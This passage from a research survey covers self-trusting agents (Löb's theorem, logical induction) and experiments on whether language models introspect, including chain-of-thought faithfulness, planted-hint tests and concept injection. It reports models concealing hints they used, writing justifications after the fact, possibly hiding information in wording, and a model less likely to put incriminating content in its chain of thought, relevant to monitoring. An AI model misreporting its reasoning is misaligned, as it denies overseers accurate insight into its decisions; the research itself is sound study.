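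Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found systems in which the trust never runs out, but these have odd features. In one version, system number *n* accepts what system *n* + 1 proves, provided that *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Any of the systems can check this condition for a particular *n*, but none can prove it for every *n*, which keeps Löb's theorem from applying. The drawback is that the first system proves that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. In another version, the systems refer to an unknown number *k*, which falls by one with each successor, and they trust their successors as long as *k* is above zero. From outside, we can see that *k* may be as large as we like, but it is hard to say what the agent would mean by it.

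Weaver's own solution replaces truth with "assertibility", roughly what a reasoner is entitled to assert. His systems can affirm their own soundness in this sense, but only without the assumption that every statement either is or is not assertible.

A more practical approach lets a system rewrite everything except the part that checks its changes. Amin (2026) describes systems in which a person or a language model proposes a change together with a proof that it preserves the important properties, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects the change. It doesn't matter how clever or unreliable the proposer is. Since the system can't rewrite the checker, someone outside the system has to make sure that the checker is correct.

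### Trust without certainty

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probability instead of proof, studying an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Such an agent can't know its own probabilities exactly. Let *S* be the sentence "I give *S* a probability below 50%." If the agent gave *S* 30% and knew it, it would know that *S* was true and should give it 100%. At 70%, it would know that *S* was false and should give it 0%.

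Their solution is to let the agent know its own probabilities to within any margin of error greater than zero. It can then give *S* exactly 50%, because it knows that its probability is extremely close to 50% but not whether it is below 50%. They proved that such a consistent assignment of probabilities exists. The agent loses very little self-knowledge, which seems worthwhile. However, no computer could calculate the probabilities.

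Three years later, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a method that a computer could in principle run. The method uses a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays £1 if the statement turns out to be a theorem. The share's price on day *n* is the probability the system assigns to the statement that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems and outputs them as it goes. The system is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

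A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs in the following sense. If *X* is some quantity it has not yet calculated, *E*ₙ(*X*) is its estimate on day *n*, and *m* is a suitable later day, then

*E*ₙ(*X*) ≈ *E*ₙ(*E*ₘ(*X*))

Its estimate today is about the same as the estimate it expects to make later. If it regularly expected its estimates to rise, a trader could get rich by buying now and selling later.

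Ideally, the system would also defer to its later self. If it learned that it would eventually give a statement a probability of at least 80%, it would give the statement at least 80% now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this rule cannot hold exactly. One counterexample is a statement that means "on day *m*, the system will give this statement a probability below 50%". Anyone who learns that the probability on day *m* will be 50% or more can conclude that the statement is false. The rule does hold if the system sees its later probabilities slightly blurred. Christiano and his colleagues made much the same concession.

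So a logical inductor can have confidence in its own reasoning without contradiction, but this is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, and the computation would be impractically slow. Confidence in its later beliefs also does not by itself give it confidence in its later decisions.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, tried to close that last gap. To maximize expected value, their agents choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites its own program. It needs to know that it will choose by the same rule later, but not what it will choose.

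The proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. The agent's rewards and punishments must depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. Each rewrite can change only one of the agent's future responses. The agent must also judge the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present the proofs as sketches and think that a realistic version would have to describe an agent with limited time to think. Logical induction is their starting point for this, but nobody has yet combined it with a satisfactory version of their decision rule.

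## A language model's account of its own reasoning

Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network produced the answer and found that it had used a different method.

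### Two paths to 95

A single unit in a network usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its activity tells a person little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement network that approximately reproduces the original but uses 30 million "features", many of which respond to something people can name, such as a number ending in 6. They could then trace which features influenced which others. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

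- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 is 15.

The estimate of 92 and the final digit 5 together give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model's explanation was partly right, because the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But the network got the first digit of 95 from its estimate, not by adding 3, 5 and a carried 1.

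The mismatch between the model's explanation of how it adds and its actual method is unsurprising, since training did not require them to match. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written. No text showed it how to add in a single pass through the network, and the two paths it uses to do so emerged as training reduced its errors.

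The researchers also checked that the features affect what the model writes. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. But the replacement network misses part of what the original does, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

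The question they asked the model was also ambiguous. A woman who had added 36 and 59 by estimating might recite the school method when asked how she got 95, because she thought they wanted her to show that the answer was right. We can't tell from one exchange whether the model lacked access to its method or also took the question as a request to justify its answer.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

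Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. A model writes a chain of thought before the answer and reads each word back in before producing the next, so the text can help produce the answer as well as describe it. A chain of thought is therefore more like the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon recommended than the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson collected. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer.

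Anthropic found that the same model's written reasoning was sometimes faithful to its internal computation and sometimes not. When the model wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

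Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may have settled on an answer already and be writing a justification for it. Researchers can plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more words, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers can alter the written steps and check whether the answers get worse as expected.
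- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can reword the text and check whether the model still succeeds.

### Planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in language models' prompts, such as a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that such cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Similarly, the shoppers who chose stockings by position did not mention position when they explained their choices.

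In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models admit to using a hint. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and picked out the cases in which the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Their score was roughly

faithfulness = cases in which the chain of thought credits the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

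with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25%, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 39%. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the main test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across all the models, the rates were lowest for hints that came from an earlier answer attributed to the model (35.5%) or from the user's opinion (53.9%).

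A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. But the gap may arise because a final answer is usually a summary and leaves out much of the reasoning.

These percentages also depend on the method or model used to judge faithfulness. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 judged DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought to be much more faithful than the older Claude 3 Opus did. The older judge's figure was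 close to Chen's. Some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from using different judges.

The Redwood researchers tested 30 models, including several from 2026. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that such tests no longer worked on its newer models because those models hardly used the hints. But the Redwood researchers found that every model they tested still sometimes followed wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them more than most and rarely mentioned doing so, whereas the earlier GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. The researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, though, and a summary might leave out a hint that the full text mentioned.

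All 30 models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is misleading, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try without using the hint. When the researchers removed questions on which this happened, the gap fell to 19 points. Perhaps a model that follows a right hint can more easily find a sound argument for the answer, and gives that argument instead of mentioning the hint.

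### Whether leaving out a hint makes an account false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can leave out a hint the model used and still be faithful. A network does many computations in parallel, and putting them into words compresses them into a few steps, so the account may be incomplete without being wrong.

This is a fair distinction, but an incomplete account can still mislead. A model might recommend an operation because the doctor asking seems to favour it, but give only medical reasons. Every reason may be true, and the model may even have used them all. But a reader would wrongly expect the model to give the same advice to a doctor with no opinion.

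The paper also offers evidence that hint tests exaggerate the problem. When allowed to reason at greater length, models in some settings mentioned hints up to 90% of the time. This suggests that they had sometimes left hints out for lack of space, although in Chen's study the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also finds that a hint the text never mentions can change the answer by changing the written steps. In such cases the written reasoning helps produce the answer, but a reader still can't tell why the model took those steps.

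A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an online post about Chen's study, thought the tests were too easy to reveal much about dangerous reasoning. A network can use a hint within a single pass, without writing anything down. A complicated plan to deceive people might take more steps than fit in one pass, so the model would have to write some of them out.

This is a good reason to read chains of thought, but it becomes weaker as models do more without writing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Davies and Bearman quote its statement that the range of tasks the model can complete without a chain of thought is "greatly expanded". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model controls the content of its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no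 evidence of hidden codes, and most of its evidence that the model can evade monitoring comes from tests that instructed it to do so. These tests measure how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour, which is different from faithfulness because a chain of thought can leave out a great deal and still reveal a plan.

### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations without planting hints. If a model attributes a diagnosis of heart disease to the patient's age, someone who reads this should be better at predicting what it will decide about a similar but younger patient. The researchers took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on health, business and ethics. They had other models predict the answer to the second case in each pair from the answer to the first, once with the explanation and once without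 it. They then calculated

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) ÷ (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₁ is the accuracy of the predictions with the explanation and *A*₀ is the accuracy without it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%, because they have removed 30% of the errors.

For the 18 models the researchers tested, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, though most of the errors remained. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

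A model's own explanations also improved predictions of its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access. But suppose one model has learned to associate heart disease mainly with age, and another mainly with chest pain. Each will tend to use that factor in its diagnoses and mention it in its explanations. Its explanations would then fit its own behaviour best, even if it had no access to how it reached a particular diagnosis.

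### Comparing a model with outside observers

Felix Binder and colleagues tested privileged access more directly in 2024. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether it would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second model did, so it can't have learned everything it knew about itself from those examples. The researchers got this result only on fairly simple tasks.

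The first model may have predicted its choice simply by beginning to make it, much as Evans thought that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. The second model might do the same and get a different result because it has different tendencies. If so, a model that closely resembled the first should predict the first model's choice nearly as well as the first model does.

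In a 2025 study of what language models know about language, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald accounted for such resemblance between models. Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and can also ask the model which sentence is more grammatical. If the model introspects to answer, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a similar model's. According to the summary by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the similarity between models explained most of this apparent advantage.

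This comparison is stricter than Binder's because it separates knowing about oneself from merely resembling oneself. But Song and colleagues had not trained their models to report on themselves, as Binder had, and they tested only knowledge of language. A model might lack privileged access to its knowledge of language and still have privileged access to its choices.

Song's group argued in another paper that introspection requires privileged access. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had suggested that a model introspects in a minimal sense when it correctly infers its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. A model could infer this from how erratic its text is. Although the setting would then be a cause of the report, anyone who read the text could draw the same conclusion. Ryle thought people know themselves in this way, but it is not introspection in the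 usual sense.

### Preferences chosen at random

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and two colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that models use common sense to guess their reasons. Their 2025 experiment had a similar design to the study Morris had led of people choosing between rental homes. They trained language models to choose between products, holidays and homes on behalf of fictional characters with randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light mattered compared with quiet. The training examples showed choices but never described the preferences behind them. The models could still report these preferences fairly accurately. Training them to do so made their reports more accurate, even about decisions the researchers had not taught them to make.

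Because the preferences were random, a model could not guess them from what people usually want. If it reports them in a separate conversation, it also cannot work them out by rereading its choices. But Morris and Plunkett later pointed out that an accurate report might still not be caused by the state it describes. For example, training a model to choose quiet washing machines for Gregor Samsa might make two separate changes to the network, one that makes it favour quiet machines and another that makes it describe Gregor as someone who likes quiet. The description would be true, but the preference that guides the choices would have no part in producing it.

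### A shared cause inside the network

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network for such a bypass. They call a report faithful if it is accurate, grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and "introspection" only if it is both. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to make choices for 100 characters. Each character has random weights for five attributes and chooses by the same kind of weighted sum as in Morris's simplest model of choices between homes. The researchers worked out the model's actual weights from its choices and compared them with the weights it reported in separate conversations.

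The table shows the average correlations at two points in the training of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Training steps | Intended weights and actual weights | Actual weights and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose, and nobody trained it to give descriptions. Of five sizes of Qwen3 model, only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. Two of the smaller ones tended to report the opposite of their preferences, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain. When they let the largest model reason in writing before it reported, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have worked out its preferences by considering imaginary choices, but the researchers tested written reasoning only on this model.

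The researchers had trained the model by adding small sets of weights, called adapters, to its layers, so they could remove what it had learned a few layers at a time. The version that reported accurately depended on layers five or six earlier than the other version did. They suspected that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences and confined the training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports became markedly more accurate, which is good evidence that the location matters because the researchers had changed it directly.

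They then tried to identify accurate reporters without reading the reports. They made 32 pairs of models and taught each pair the preferences of one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then scored the similarity of the two patterns, with 1 meaning the same pattern and 0 meaning no relation. The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but it relied most on layer 49 in the others.

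These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by turning off all the newly trained weights except those that mattered most for one task, then measuring how much of the model's behaviour on the other task remained. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many sets of weights to keep the same amount of that behaviour.

This is better evidence against a bypass than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the same weights guide the choices and the reports. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so we cannot tell from a score whether a particular model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe. The researchers had also built all the accurate reporters on the version with 3,000 training steps and all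 the others on the version with 1,000, so the longer training might itself have made the two patterns more alike.

### Whether stored self-knowledge is introspection

Atkinson and colleagues ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute while making its decision, but the model has not made a decision in that conversation. At most, it is reporting a standing preference, whereas Morris's participants had just made 100 choices and were reporting on how they made them.

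That need not disqualify it, since people's desires can be standing ones too. Anna wants a quiet flat even while she is thinking about something else. She might know this because she asks herself what she wants, and the desire itself leads her to answer "somewhere quiet". Or she might remember her sister telling her that she always picks quiet places. Both answers would be correct, so accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The difference is that the first is grounded in the desire itself, while the second comes from stored information about Anna that her sister also has.

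It is also unclear whose preferences the model reports. Someone who read hundreds of Gregor Samsa's choices could learn to imitate them and later realise that Gregor cares about noise. She would be describing something she had learned about Gregor, and might learn nothing about what she herself wants. A sceptic can describe the trained models in the same way. This casts doubt on whether the preferences are the model's own, but not on the finding that choices and reports can share a cause.

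Even if such reports count as introspection, they concern what training has stored in the weights. A model could report all its stored preferences correctly and still have no access to the activations that occur while it works out an answer, such as those that produced 95.

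## Altering a language model's internal state and asking what it notices

An experimenter can test whether a language model has access to its present activations by changing them in a way the model could not guess from the text, then asking it what has changed. Morris and colleagues had suggested a similar test for people, but nobody can put a chosen thought into a person's brain. Engineers can do something close to this with a language model, because they can read and overwrite every number the network computes. Lindsey (2026) ran this kind of test on nine of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

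### How concept injection works

The method is called concept injection. Suppose the concept is bread:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it starts to answer.
2. Do the same for many other words and average the results.
3. Subtract the average from the activations for bread. Whatever all such requests have in common cancels out, leaving a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
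4. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. In the injection trials, add the vector to the activations at the same layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer. In the control trials, add nothing.

If *h* is the list of activations at that layer and *v* is the vector for bread, the injection replaces *h* with

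*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* is the strength of the injection. Researchers already used such vectors to steer models, since a strong enough dose of *v* makes a model talk about bread. Lindsey's question was whether a model could also report that something had happened to it.

The text is the same in both kinds of trial, so a model cannot tell them apart by reading the question.

### Four criteria

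A correct answer might still not be introspective. Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as a sign of introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** As in Atkinson and colleagues' study, the description has to arise from the state it describes. A model that calls itself a neural network because its developers trained it to say so is accurate, but its description is not grounded.
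- **Internality.** The influence of the state does not pass through the model's own earlier words. If a model steered towards bread writes three sentences about loaves and then remarks that it seems obsessed with bread, it may have learned this by reading its own text.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before it says so, instead of simply turning the state into words.

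Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because of that inclination. The answer is true but involves no recognition. Asking whether the model detects an injected thought is a better test, because an inclination to say "love" does not by itself lead the model to say "yes". Lindsey treats success on this question as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, but does not claim to have found the representation itself.

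### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey injected 50 randomly chosen words. A trial succeeded if the model coherently reported an injected thought before using the word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models reported an injection in any of 100 control trials. This success rate is unreliable, but a model that was only guessing would sometimes have claimed an injection in the control trials and would seldom have named the right word.

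The failures took several forms:

- The model denied detecting anything, especially when the injection was weak.
- It denied detecting anything but used the concept anyway. After an injection of "ocean", one denial continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."
- A strong injection took over the answer. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".
- It reported the injection only after using the word. One answer denied any injected thought, described the model's mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. This fails the criterion of internality.
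- Some unreleased versions of the models, trained to refuse as few requests as possible, reported injections in control trials.

To check whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the same injections did not produce more yeses. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and even then it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yeses from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers seemed to describe the injected concept.

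The successful answers often included details that the test could not check, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey warns that the models may have made up these details, and draws no conclusion about whether the models have experiences.

These results are for models from 2025. Opus 4.1 was the newest model Lindsey tested, and most later studies used smaller models with public weights, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

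### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey's next experiment resembles the one in which people explained a choice of photograph they had not made. It used prefilling, in which an experimenter writes part of a model's answer for it. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that. The usual answer was that it was an accident.

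Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. Opus 4.1 called the answer an accident less often, and it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer. So the model's judgement about whether it had meant the word depended on its activations before the word appeared, as well as on the text.

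This is good evidence that a model uses its earlier states even when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. But it doesn't show that the model remembers an intention. The model might instead work out again which word suits the sentence, and find that "bread" fits because its activations now include the concept of bread. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between looking up a stored intention and recomputing the answer from the text.

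To test whether models can control their internal states, Lindsey also asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for aquariums. The match was stronger when models were told to think about aquariums, but most showed some match even when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the match disappeared by the last layer, so the model represented aquariums without becoming more likely to write the word. Lindsey notes that such control may not require introspection.

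### A circuit that says "no" by default

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, with Lindsey as an adviser, looked for the mechanism behind such reports in models with public weights, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They separated detection (reporting that a concept was injected) from identification (naming the concept). Identification is less surprising, since adding "bread" to a network's activations already makes it more likely to say "bread".

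The researchers traced detection to two groups of features, the same kind of unit used in earlier work on how Claude adds 36 and 59. "Gate" features are active when nothing unusual has happened, and they push the model towards answering no. Earlier layers contain a very large number of "evidence carrier" features. An injection activates some of these, and they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. When the researchers set the most important gates back to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they disabled the evidence carriers for the leading gate, that gate became about twice as active.

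The mechanism for detecting injected concepts is more complicated than a single direction in the activations that pushes the model towards answering "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between them, in one direction and then the other. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections, whereas with a single "yes" direction, reversing a vector that pushed towards "yes" would push towards "no".

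Nobody had trained these models to detect injections, so Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which the ability appeared. They used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. After pretraining, and after training on examples of good answers, the model often reported injections but could not tell real ones from controls. It could tell them apart only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The researchers then retrained the earlier version in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

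| Further training | Detections minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
| Better answers only | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter. Pairs from any one subject area were enough to produce some ability, so the subject seems not to matter. The experiments do not show why learning to prefer good answers would help a model notice changes in its own activations.

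Refusal training seems to hide part of a model's ability to detect injections. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Models may learn in post-training to deny having thoughts, which may explain some of their failures to report an injection.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

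Macar's group found that detection and identification depend on largely different layers. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that the detection mechanism gives a model hardly any information about what was injected. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials with a usable answer but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials.

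The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. They were common, concrete and pleasant things. Three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had detected the concept imprecisely, one would expect related guesses, such as "cake" for bread or "lake" for ocean.

Further experiments supported the same conclusion. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while right ones took up to about 43, depending on the layer. The model seems to detect that something is odd before it guesses the concept, and continued injection seems to gradually shift the guess towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare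 this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

Their control questions make the detections less impressive. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this did not happen, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these answers, so some detection remains after subtracting the rates of those answers. But part of the raw detection rate must come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

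### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may also contain evidence of an injection that its answer does not reveal. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. A trace of the injection remained, because a model stores intermediate results for each token it reads. With a plain question, the probability of a yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading only the answers would have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

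The researchers then estimated what the network would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. After an injection, "yes" became much more likely in the later layers, most clearly around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but the last few layers largely suppressed it. Adding to the prompt a document that explained how a model might access its stored results and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability of a "yes" answer to 39.9% with an injection, compared with 0.8% without one.

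It is unclear what the document did. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text worked even better, giving an average accuracy of 84% across injection and control trials. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. The document probably changed how easily an existing signal passed through the last layers. Given these results, it is unlikely to have taught the models a method of introspection.

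Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave their model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. In the best condition, when its answer was read from a late layer, the model picked "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never picked "cats" or "bread". They take this as evidence that the model has some access to the content of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection makes the model more likely to produce the concept's name, so it could pick the concept from a list without recognising that anyone had injected it, which is also the problem with the question about "love".

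In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters whether someone had altered their computation, and found no ability to detect alterations. The models' answers ranked a real alteration above a sham one 50.07% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet in two of the models, a simple classifier reading the same activations could tell real alterations from sham ones with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model stated lower confidence after real alterations, although its yes-or-no answer never changed.

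The small size of these models alone does not explain the failure, since other researchers have succeeded with models of 4 billion to 12 billion parameters. The kind of alteration may matter more. Ferrara altered several kinds of internal component and did not always inject a concept, and the researchers who succeeded searched for the layers, strengths and sometimes the concepts that worked best.

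### Whether the models detect an injection or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even accurate detection would not establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that nobody could produce the report from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report has to come from a state about another state of the same system, such as one that represents "my normal processing was disturbed", rather than from a first-order state, which is about the world or a task.

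Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model examples from each group, and asked it to sort new ones. It did fairly well, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the initial encoding of the words, before the network had processed them, and the classifier did as well as the model or better. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In a second study, models had to predict how strongly they held a belief that conflicted with the prompt. They were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 48% to 57% for classifiers given only two of the names involved.

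Concept injection meets the first condition because the text stays the same. But every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone and put sentences such as "You are obsessed with apples" in the prompt. This would make the model's state unusual through the text alone. A model that detects injections in particular should not report one in these trials.

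Models often reported an injection when only the prompt was manipulating them. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between an injection and no injection, it reported an injection in 10.9% of real injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials. This comparison is a little unfair, because the model had no way to say that the prompt was manipulating it. When given that as a third answer, models still failed to separate the two kinds of manipulation reliably. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one wording of the question.

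| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The second row supports the objection, since Llama attributed injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. The third row is harder to interpret. Llama answered "nothing" in most of the gaslight trials, although the manipulation was in the prompt. If it were responding to oddness in general, it should have flagged those trials more often, unless the injections were more disruptive. Llama may have failed partly because it didn't understand the task. With the researchers' main wording, it chose "injection" too often regardless of what they had done.

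Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because its weights are not public. Their best settings also injected the concept very early in the network, at the second layer for Llama 70B, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best two-thirds of the way through. A change so close to the input may affect the network much as different words would, and an injection would then be harder to tell from a prompt. Their experiment still shows that success with two kinds of trial is weaker evidence than it seemed.

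The second condition is harder to test. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect many injections, and its reports would be accurate and grounded, but like a thermostat, it would not represent its own processing. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could pass their three-way test this way, and think researchers will have to look inside the network to find out whether it did.

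### Finding where the change is

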